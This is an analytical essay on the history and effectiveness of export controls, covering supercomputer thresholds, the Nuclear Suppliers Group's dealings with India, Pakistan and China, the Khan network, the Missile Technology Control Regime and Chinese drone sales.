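After a later Cray sale to India broke down, Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, argued that India's having to build its own supercomputers "vindicates our policy", while an official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the episode a "horror story". Both are quoted in a news story reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Milhollin had a point, since India spent years and much engineering talent on machines that were harder to use. But PARAM appeared only four years after the compromise over the Cray, and no American controlled access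 to it.

### When a threshold makes sense

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments paid for a study of where the control threshold should be. The study, by Goodman and colleagues, began with three conditions for having a threshold at all: some important military problems must require a powerful computer, some hostile or worrying state must be capable of using one on those problems, and it must be possible to keep the computer from that state.

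From these they derived a range for the control threshold. The bottom is the most powerful computer the target can get despite the controls, whether by building it or by buying a Western machine that nobody can track. The top is the computing power needed for the least demanding important application above that level. A threshold below the range burdens exporters and denies the target nothing, while one above it lets the target buy a computer powerful enough for that application. If the target can already get enough computing power for every important application, no sensible threshold is left.

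To find the bottom of the range, the researchers looked at what makes a computer hard to track: small size, low price, sales through dealers, a large number already installed, and easy upgrading. One Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A customer could buy the small version legally and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. The researchers assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale. That put the bottom at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, and they expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 by the end of the decade.

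To find the top of the range, the researchers asked engineers about the smallest computer on which they could do their jobs. One cluster of applications, including work on acoustic sensors and radar, needed about 7,000 Mtops. Another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. So a usable range existed in 1995, but it was narrow and would soon close unless more demanding applications appeared. Most of the original case for the controls had already gone. The researchers concluded that exporters could no longer withhold the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon.

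The government adopted the 7,000 figure for civilian buyers in countries such as India and China, but set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000, well below the level the study considered enforceable. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, notes that officials could not explain this choice. The auditors also criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and for estimating that anywhere from 200 to several thousand units would be too many to track. The researchers had not assessed what the target countries could do with the machines, because the US government had not collected the information. The auditors found no foreign company selling comparable computers to those countries without restrictions.

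The argument was mainly about losing track of American machines rather than about foreign competitors, so the last of these objections addresses only part of it. There was some evidence that machines had gone astray. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, allegedly after a distributor in Hong Kong sold it without a licence, and went back to the United States in November 1997. But the auditors were right that the two-year rule was based on judgement rather than measurement.

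They also reported an Energy Department finding that how much a faster computer helps a nuclear weapons programme depends on the data the programme has from real explosions. This complicates any threshold, because India and Pakistan could make better use of the same machines, of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops, after their tests of May 1998 than before.

### How clusters closed the range

A cluster is a set of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. Goodman and colleagues knew that nobody could control clusters, but left them out when calculating the bottom of the range. The networks of 1995 were ten to a hundred times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine, so a cluster could match a supercomputer only on certain problems.

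Five years later, this exception was hard to sustain. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts, well above the threshold of 28,000 for India and China. The White House had chosen that threshold because it expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 Mtops to be on general sale within months. It had considered individual computers but had not allowed for buyers combining them. One of the clusters illustrated in the report was at a research centre in India.

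Clusters were still awkward to use. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told the auditors that running one was harder than building it, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This extra labour was a real burden, heavier for some problems than for others, but export officials had no means of increasing it. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, and kept them only because Congress had written them into law.

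### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

China began building supercomputers before India did. Engineers at a military university in Changsha set out in 1978 to make a counterpart to the first Cray, and their Galaxy-1 passed its state tests in 1983. In the 1990s Chinese institutes, like Indian ones, turned to linking Western microprocessors.

The same university, now called the National University of Defense Technology, later built Tianhe-2 from 80,000 Intel processors. In June 2013 Tianhe-2 ranked first on the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 34 petaflops (quadrillion floating-point operations per second). Its builders planned to roughly double its theoretical peak speed, again with Intel chips.

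Since the chips were ordinary commercial products, American officials targeted the buyer. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to supply the project. Intel applied, and the department refused, a decision that became public in April 2015. In February 2015 the department had also put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List of restricted buyers, stating that it believed the Tianhe machines were being used for nuclear explosive activities.

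In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It reached 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, using 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Many people concluded that the refusal had backfired by pushing China to make its own chips.

The dates make that unlikely. Designing a new processor and building a supercomputer around it usually takes several years, but TaihuLight appeared 14 months after the refusal became public and less than two years after Intel learned that it needed a licence. An earlier Sunway machine had run on Chinese processors in 2011, and TaihuLight's builders were a separate organisation from the university that had lost its Intel supply. Their programme was under way well before 2014 and would very probably have produced the machine without the refusal.

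The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. Its builders replaced most of its Intel chips, the accelerators that did the bulk of the arithmetic, with their own Matrix-2000. They described a Chinese accelerator publicly in July 2015, so they too must have begun before the refusal, but losing the Intel option gave them a strong reason to finish it and use it. The upgrade had been due in 2015, but the rebuilt machine did not enter the ranking until June 2018, at 61 petaflops. The refusal therefore probably hastened a Chinese substitute and delayed this one project by two to three years, though some of that delay might have happened anyway.

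TaihuLight also had a weakness similar to PARAM's. The Top500 test mainly measures arithmetic speed. On a second test, which depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2. It was still useful for science, and Chinese researchers won the field's main prize that year with an atmospheric simulation that ran on it. Few other Chinese supercomputers used domestic processors. Intel supplied the processors for about nine-tenths of the machines on the June 2016 list, including most of those in China.

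## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, India and Pakistan

American officials hesitated to sell India a supercomputer in the 1980s partly because India had exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in the mid-1950s, and the United States had provided the heavy water it needed. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test peaceful. No international inspectors checked how India used them, partly because the deal was older than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now does such inspections.

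*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, played nuclear suppliers off against each other. In July 1955 Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the many benefits the Soviet Union could provide. They also told Britain they were negotiating with France, and Britain then gave India the design of its first research reactor on better terms than the French had offered. An American firm contributed to the design of the plant that separated India's plutonium, apparently without needing a US licence.

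Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage with a formula. A buyer that can approach n suppliers and sets r of them bidding against each other has n!/(r!(n−r)!) possible groups of bidders, or 210 for ten suppliers and four bidders. The formula exaggerates this advantage, because two determined rivals are enough for a bidding war and a ninth or tenth supplier adds little. But nuclear suppliers did compete on inspection terms as well as price, and they still do.

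### The treaty bargain and the London guidelines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was already meant to prevent tests like India's. Ireland had begun calling for such a treaty in the 1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union started drafting it in the mid-1960s, according to Gibbons (2021). Signatories without nuclear weapons promised never to seek them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In exchange, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and suppliers would help them develop it. Some proposals for AI now borrow this bargain of technology for restraint. India refused to sign the treaty, as did France, a major nuclear exporter.

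The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, but did not define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, a committee of exporters under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger drew up a list of such items, known as the trigger list because selling any of them triggered the requirement for safeguards. The list did not cover know-how, and France did not belong to the committee. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes an American warning, dating from before India's test, that other suppliers might ignore the list if France undercut them.

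After the test Kissinger, then US secretary of state, decided to bring together the main suppliers, whether or not they had signed the treaty. He preferred a small, discreet meeting to a large conference, and did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". The seven suppliers that met in London in 1975 included the Soviet Union. French diplomats feared that developing countries would see the group as a cartel, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. The United States accepted this condition because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without France.

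To bring France in, the United States, Britain and Canada gave up the rule they most wanted, which France refused to accept. It would have made suppliers insist on full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, not only the imported ones. Without that rule, a buyer could learn from an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one next to it. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, describes a British alternative nicknamed "contamination", under which any plant that handled inspected material would also be inspected. British officials did not expect France to like this either, but hoped that it might then accept a compromise, which it did not.

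The guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, required buyers to guard the material, accept inspection of what they had bought and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers were to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for a bomb. George Vest, a senior State Department official, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon on its own.

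The group then did not meet again until 1991. France worried about how developing countries would react to further meetings, and the Carter administration had turned its attention to an international study of reprocessing. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards.

### Pakistan buys what nobody had listed

Pakistan had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Under American pressure, France decided to cancel the sale, and Stewart reports that it told Pakistan in March 1977. The cancellation was a success for the suppliers, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a subcontractor of URENCO, a European enrichment consortium. He passed URENCO's designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Pakistan in 1974 and went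 home the next year to run the programme. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

Any supplier would have noticed an order for a complete enrichment plant, but Pakistan bought parts and general industrial equipment, much of it from companies that already supplied URENCO. The London group had discussed such dual-use goods, which it called "grey areas", but had not agreed on any controls for them.

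In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices common in elevators and other machinery, for its centrifuges. One trade official doubted that export controls would work and worried about British exports, but gave in two years later because there seemed to be no other way to stop a sale. Britain then had to persuade other countries to act. It approached five that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. It did not approach a third group that could have started making them, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil.

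The London group was the obvious place to raise Pakistan's purchases of dual-use goods, even though it was no longer meeting. But British officials did not want to let Moscow exploit the issue in Pakistan, and France preferred informal contacts. In 1981 Britain tried the Zangger Committee, whose mandate covered equipment made specially for nuclear use and was poorly suited to dual-use goods. Some governments controlled these goods during the 1980s and others did not, so Pakistan could keep looking for the most willing seller.

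The United States, the member most committed to stopping Pakistan, also held back after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

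American officials concluded in the early 1980s that China, which belonged to neither the treaty nor the suppliers' group, had given Pakistan a bomb design. Khan later wrote that China had also supplied enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. No member would have sold Pakistan such things, and China probably didn't supply them mainly for money, since India was a rival of both countries. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found, using data on sensitive nuclear transfers, that strategic motives explained such help much better than commercial ones. That finding is a difficulty for Gheorghe's theory, which treats competition for market share as the main reason suppliers sell. It is a worse problem for a supplier regime, because an outsider that wants the buyer to succeed won't respond to an offer to share the market.

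### Iraq and the repair of the regime

The Nuclear Suppliers Group started meeting again because of Iraq. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected the sites it declared, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and set out to make the listed equipment itself.

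The members met in The Hague in March 1991, and a working group drafted common controls on dual-use goods in only nine months. The members adopted these in 1992, along with full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. France had dropped its objection, and it joined the treaty that August. Stewart argues that the group became a functioning regime only then. By then, sixteen years had passed since Britain first noticed the inverters, and by most accounts Pakistan could already build a bomb.

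Stewart's history is at odds with Gheorghe's description of the group as a highly effective cartel from 1975, but both accounts can be right. Gheorghe counted sales of complete facilities and left out the trade in parts, which Pakistan relied on. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, so the guidelines probably did what they were designed to do, but they left buyers free to purchase parts.

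### The Khan network as a supplier

In the late 1980s, Khan's purchasing network began selling centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Pakistan, which the suppliers had failed to stop, had become the source of backfill for other states. Pakistani governments have blamed Khan personally, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt that he alone was responsible, because the government had shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

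Some of the manufacturing took place in countries that nobody regarded as nuclear suppliers. A Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge components to order for a trading firm in Dubai, and later said it had not known what they were for. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities had a ship carrying these parts to Libya divert to an Italian port, where they removed the cargo. Malaysia belonged to none of the supplier regimes and did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

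Libya gave up its programme two months after the seizure. It had spent heavily, but much of the equipment was still in crates, like some of the machines the Soviet Union acquired and could not use. The seizure strengthened the case against Libya's leaders, who were already negotiating with Britain and the United States to end the country's isolation. An intelligence operation and the prospect of better relations therefore did at least as much as export licensing to stop Libya.

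The UN Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to maintain export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. The resolution gave supplier regimes the legal obligation on outsiders that they had always lacked. Many outsiders have since adopted the regimes' lists to avoid writing their own. Reitmann (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some of the world's largest shipping hubs belong to no regime but have become models of enforcement. But nobody verifies how well any state applies the lists, whether or not it belongs to the group.

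Gheorghe sees the network's customers as exceptions that show the strength of the cartel, since Iran and North Korea had to buy from another outsider. She credits Pakistani enrichment technology with enabling North Korea to become a nuclear weapons state. That is hard to reconcile with North Korea's first test, in 2006, which used plutonium from a reactor it had built itself. Pakistani centrifuges gave it a second way to make bombs. The network probably saved Iran years, since Iran had no comparable programme of its own when it began buying.

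### India's waiver

India was largely cut off from nuclear trade for 34 years after its test. Canada stopped work on a second power reactor in Rajasthan, but Indian engineers finished it and adapted its design for a series of domestic reactors. A 1978 American law ended fuel supplies to two reactors the United States had built at Tarapur, near Bombay. France took over in the 1980s, with American consent.

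Export controls slowed India's production of nuclear electricity. In the 1980s its planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts of capacity by 2000, but they reached less than 3,000. Problems with money and management also contributed to the shortfall. By 2008 India's mines could not supply enough uranium, and its reactors were running at about half their capacity. The weapons programme suffered less, because a modest arsenal needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, and India tested five more devices in 1998. The controls therefore had their greater effect on civilian nuclear power, which the treaty was supposed to encourage.

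Some members made sales before the rules changed. From the late 1990s Russia sold India fuel and equipment under two exceptions to the guidelines. One allows sales essential to a reactor's safety, and the other, the "grandfather" clause, allows sales under agreements that predate the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards. Reitmann reports that other members thought Russia had offered too little evidence of a safety problem, and that the agreement it cited was only a general framework with no commitment to supply anything.

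In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the group to exempt India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection. It also agreed to conclude an Additional Protocol, a stricter form of inspection agreement, to follow the group's export guidelines and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

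Supporters of the waiver could say that conditional sales had given inspectors access to more Indian reactors, which decades of denial had not. But India chose which facilities to call civilian, and its promise to maintain the test moratorium conceded little because it had declared the moratorium itself in 1998. Critics argued that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for weapons. Reitmann adds that India's civilian and military programmes remain somewhat entangled, with nuclear material passing between them. The waiver also showed other states that a sufficiently important country could keep its nuclear weapons and still get most of what treaty members had been promised for forgoing them.

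The waiver gave India access to supply but not membership, and the group's members have disagreed ever since about admitting it. Supporters argue that India's membership would strengthen the regime. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, and that the group should not admit a nuclear-armed state that has rejected the treaty. Pakistan also wants to join, and its record with Khan makes agreement even less likely. Because the group works by consensus, whichever country joined first could block the other.

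### China as a supplier and then a member

China moved towards the regime in stages. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan specialised magnets for its centrifuges. The United States threatened sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. The next year it joined the Zangger Committee and agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The United States then allowed American companies to sell China reactor technology under a 1985 agreement between the two governments that had never taken effect.

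This is one of the better examples of a supplier influencing a powerful outsider. The United States offered to sell China something it wanted and could not easily get elsewhere on the same terms, but made the sale conditional on how China treated third countries. Like the Soviet Union before it, China already had nuclear weapons and a growing interest in limiting their spread.

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, in Punjab, and had agreed to build another. The guidelines forbade new sales because Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, but China invoked the grandfather clause. It later said the older agreements also covered a third and fourth reactor at Chashma, and then built two much larger ones near Karachi. As they had with Russia's sales to India, other members objected that the document China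 cited was not a supply contract, but China went ahead.

After the group exempted India in 2008, it was also harder to object on principle to China's nuclear exports to Pakistan. The United States had sought permission for its exception, while China asserted that it needed none. Still, Pakistan could reasonably complain that India had got a better deal.

Even so, the Chinese sales of the 2000s were much less dangerous than what China had provided in the 1980s. The IAEA inspects the power reactors China built, although it cannot inspect Pakistan's military facilities. China's membership probably explains only a little of the improvement, since most of it came before China joined in 2004. Membership gave other governments a rule to cite and a place to complain, but no way to stop the sales.

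### How much credit the supply controls deserve

Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and one, South Africa, gave them up. Many officials in the 1960s expected far more states to acquire them. Defenders of supply controls can fairly ask why so few states have the bomb if the controls let so much through.

Gheorghe argues that the great powers suppressed competition among suppliers once their own rivalry eased. To test this, she compiled a history of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014 from sources in eight languages, identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

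| Period | Relations among the great powers | States that acquired the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense US–Soviet rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder US–Soviet rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | American dominance | 1 |

The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one in 24 years. The trend fits the theory, but there are only ten cases, and several other things changed in the mid-1970s. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, argues that the spread of the treaty, nuclear-weapon-free zones and norms against the bomb could explain the same decline. He adds that suppliers may have learned from India what was unsafe to sell, in which case they would have become more cautious after 1974 regardless of relations between Washington and Moscow.

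Gheorghe's best evidence is South Korea, which tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s. American intelligence analysts thought it could have a nuclear weapon within ten years. The United States got France to agree to withdraw from the sale in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and ended its effort by 1981. The suppliers acted together, as the theory predicts, but South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence and most of its nuclear industry. A buyer without those ties would have had less reason to give in. Pakistan also lost its French plant but continued its nuclear weapons effort.

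Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the treaty and the cartel in one explanation. They built a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how each side's best choice depends on the others', and compared its predictions with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They argue that most states willingly give up the bomb as long as they expect their neighbours to do the same, and that the superpowers have to coerce the few that hold out. Coercion is practical only because there are so few holdouts, which is partly because states expect to be coerced if they hold out. The superpowers also had to act together, since neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other armed its friends.

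The model implies that the regime as a whole reduced proliferation substantially, but it does not isolate the effect of export controls. It also depends on two powers both wanting to stop the spread. In Maddux's collection, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Leopoldo Nuti objects that the superpowers began cooperating mainly because each had become able to destroy the other.

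*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) challenges supply controls most directly. It examines centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He concludes that nearly every state could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controllable materials, and that governments should focus on why states want the bomb.

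A state that has centrifuges still has much to do before it has an arsenal. Iraq and Libya badly wanted the bomb and bought a great deal abroad, but both failed, which the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes largely to weak state institutions. Even with stolen designs and foreign suppliers, Pakistan needed years. Foreign help must still have been useful, since these governments paid so much for it. Kemp's argument is strongest for technically competent states, and not all the states that most wanted the bomb were competent.

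Brazil is a better case for Kemp. In a later book, *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe counts it among the latecomers that faced coordinated supplier restrictions. But Brazil announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium in a secret programme, and Argentina had made a similar announcement in 1983. Both had achieved enrichment, the step that suppliers were trying to block. They stopped short of the bomb as civilian governments replaced military ones, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

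Supply controls cannot explain the restraint of Japan or Germany either, since both have long had the industry to build a weapon. American protection, domestic politics and the treaty explain much more. The controls seem to have mattered most for states that wanted the bomb and could not build it alone. Even then, success usually depended on something else, such as South Korea's alliance with the United States, the inspections and sanctions imposed on Iraq after its defeat, or Libya's wish to end its isolation. Sanctions may also have deterred some states from ever starting a weapons program, though such successes are hard to see. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States.

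The delay that supplier restrictions caused is hard to measure in years. Analysts had expected South Korea to get a weapon within a decade, and it never did, but several kinds of pressure contributed to that outcome. Losing the French plant probably did not delay Pakistan's first bomb by much. But Pakistan did not make plutonium for weapons until around 2000, so the cancellation may have limited the size and variety of its arsenal for two decades. India's first test came ten years after it had produced plutonium, but suppliers were still competing to sell to it for most of that time.

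Early suggests a future test of the rival explanations. If Gheorghe is right, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology should rise sharply as more great powers compete. They should stay low if the explanation is instead strong norms or lessons learned. One condition that worries Gheorghe has already appeared. Reitmann reports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group now share less information about the exports they refuse, because they are reluctant to give it to governments they see as rivals.

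## The Missile Technology Control Regime and the drone market

A nuclear weapon is of limited use without a way to deliver it, and by the early 1980s several states with nuclear ambitions were also building rockets. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a 2025 paper that calls for radical reform of missile controls, the Reagan administration could treat missiles like fighter aircraft, which the United States sold to its friends, or like the nuclear weapons they might carry. The administration chose the second approach, and in 1987 the United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

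### The rule and its two numbers

The regime is strictest about Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and their main subsystems, such as rocket stages. Under the MTCR guidelines, members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" any request for these items, whatever the buyer wants them for. Each government makes the final decision, and may still approve a sale on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances. Members may not export the factories that make these items at all, because a factory would create a new supplier. Category II is looser and covers dual-use parts and many smaller drones, which governments judge case by case.

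Both numbers came from a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983, according to a history quoted by CSIS and written by Richard Speier, an American official who worked on the regime. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre where it expected such missiles to spread, and allowed for launchers well behind the front line and targets well beyond it. The same rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead, and this trade-off between range and payload soon caused a dispute with China.

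### The end of the Condor II

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were jointly developing the Condor II, a solid-fuel missile meant to carry about 500 kilograms for roughly 1,000 kilometres. Argentina did much of the engineering, Iraq provided much of the money, and a group of European companies sold them the know-how. Several of the companies were in West Germany and Italy, both founding members of the regime. Under American pressure the two governments curtailed the companies' help, and the partners had particular trouble obtaining guidance technology. In June 1988 American customs officers arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California who was trying to smuggle restricted materials to Egypt for the project.

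Export controls made the Condor missile slower and more expensive to develop, but other pressures ended the programme. Egypt, which depended on American aid, withdrew in 1989 after the smuggling case had embarrassed it in Washington. Carlos Menem became president of Argentina that year, during hyperinflation, and wanted American support with the country's debts. His government cancelled the Condor in 1991 over the air force's objections, and Argentina joined the regime in 1993. CSIS includes Iraq among the countries where the regime helped stem or roll back missile programmes, but Iraq continued with its own version of the missile until it lost the Gulf War, after which UN inspectors destroyed the factories. In Argentina, as in South Korea in the 1970s, the restrictions delayed development long enough for the government, which needed American goodwill, to change its mind.

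### China's M-11 and North Korea's Scuds

In 1988, China sold Saudi Arabia dozens of missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres. The uproar helped strengthen the new regime, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI. China then agreed to supply Pakistan with the M-11, a mobile solid-fuel missile. China said the M-11 could carry 800 kilograms just under 300 kilometres, which would have kept it out of Category I. American officials replied that it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead.

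Sanctions and promises then alternated for a decade. The United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in June 1991 and lifted them in March 1992, after China promised to observe the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over further shipments to Pakistan. It lifted these after China agreed in October 1994 not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which settled the argument about the warhead. By then American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that Pakistan already had more than thirty M-11s in crates. The US government did not formally find that China had transferred Category I items until November 2000. It then waived the sanctions on China in return for promises not to help other states build nuclear-capable missiles and to publish a control list. China published the list in 2002.

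The pressure had some effect, since China seems to have stopped selling Pakistan complete missiles of this class after the early 1990s. But Chinese companies kept selling parts and know-how, and Pakistan learned to make solid-fuel missiles itself. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) still named Chinese entities as the major source of missile equipment for Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. The Bucy Report had urged the United States to guard know-how more closely than products, and by that reasoning this trade was more harmful than the sale of a few dozen missiles.

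The United States could offer China trade and satellite launches, but it had little to withhold from North Korea. Around 1980 North Korea obtained Soviet Scud missiles, probably from Egypt, and copied them. From 1987 it sold the copies to Iran for use against Iraq, and later to Syria, Libya and Yemen. In the 1990s it sold the larger Nodong to Iran and Pakistan, which both based their own missiles on it.

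In December 2002, Spanish sailors boarded a freighter in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scuds under a cargo of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because international law did not forbid the sale. The UN Security Council did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006, after the country tested a nuclear device.

In talks in 2000, North Korea asked the United States for a billion dollars a year to stop selling missiles. The Clinton administration refused to pay cash but discussed other forms of compensation, and it left office before reaching a deal. North Korea's missile sales had already declined from their peak, partly because some of its best customers could by then make missiles themselves.

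### India's cryogenic engine

India wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, to lift heavier communications satellites. In January 1991 its space agency signed a contract with Glavkosmos, a Soviet space-trading organisation, for engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could contribute to long-range missiles, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. Many Indians suspected commercial motives, since an American company had competed for the contract.

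Russia, which did not join the regime until 1995, agreed in July 1993 to withhold the manufacturing technology and sell India only finished engines. Around the same time, the United States let Russia into the market for launching Western satellites and gave it a part in the planned space station. As with China's nuclear exports a few years later, Washington changed an outside supplier's behaviour by offering it something valuable.

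India started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the next succeeded in January 2014, twenty and a half years after Russia cut back the deal. The restriction caused only part of that delay, because India would also have needed years to master the Russian design. India acquired the technology for France's Viking engine in 1974, tested its own version in 1985 and flew it in 1993. At the same pace, it would have tested a licensed Russian engine in about 2002 and flown it in about 2010, 11 and 19 years after the contract. By that estimate, the restriction delayed India by roughly 4 years, or by 12 if India could have flown the Russian engine as soon as it had tested it.

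Even some of those years had other causes. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, on espionage charges that investigators later found false. The failed flight in 2010 led to almost four years of further work. India also had the finished Russian engines, which it flew from 2001, so it could launch satellites while it developed its own engine.

The delay did little to keep India from having missiles. A cryogenic rocket makes a poor weapon because its crew must load extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. India had also tested the Agni, a ballistic missile that didn't need a cryogenic engine, in 1989.

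### Chinese drones for buyers the United States refused

The regime covered unmanned aircraft because most in use in 1987 were targets for missile tests or short-range scouts. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) point out in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that modern drones are much more like aeroplanes, since they can fly for hours or days and return to base. But because the American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms well beyond 300 kilometres, the presumption of denial applied to it as it did to a ballistic missile.

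By September 2025 the United States had exported Category I drones only to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In the 2010s the United States turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Jordan then bought China's CH-4, the Emirates bought the Wing Loong, and Saudi Arabia bought aircraft from both series. The Cipher Brief also lists Pakistan, Nigeria and Iraq among China's customers. *China's Drone Diplomacy*, a scholarly chapter, finds that buyers wanted affordable airpower as well as an alternative to suppliers such as the United States.

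China, which is not a member but promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, says its export models fall just below Category I. The maker of the Wing Loong II advertises a weapons load of 480 kilograms, just under the 500-kilogram threshold. But the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China and the Emirates as exporters of Category I drones. An Emirati representative denied that the country makes or exports them.

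Chinese sellers also imposed fewer conditions on their customers. Under a 2015 American policy, buyers of American military drones had to follow international humanitarian law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off parts and ammunition if they broke the rules, and at one point France needed its permission to deploy armed Reapers. When the United States refused a sale, it lost this influence as well as the revenue. In 2016 it tried to negotiate common export standards, and 53 countries agreed to begin discussions. China did not join, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Future of Warfare* (2018) found that the effort had failed.

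### How many buyers China added

According to Horowitz and colleagues, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. During the same period the United States exported armed drones only to France. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites SIPRI's count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about a decade.

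Without Chinese backfill, seven countries would have acquired armed drones in those years instead of 18, assuming none of China's 11 customers could have found another source. The real effect was probably smaller, because some of the 11 could have bought from Israel or Turkey or developed their own.

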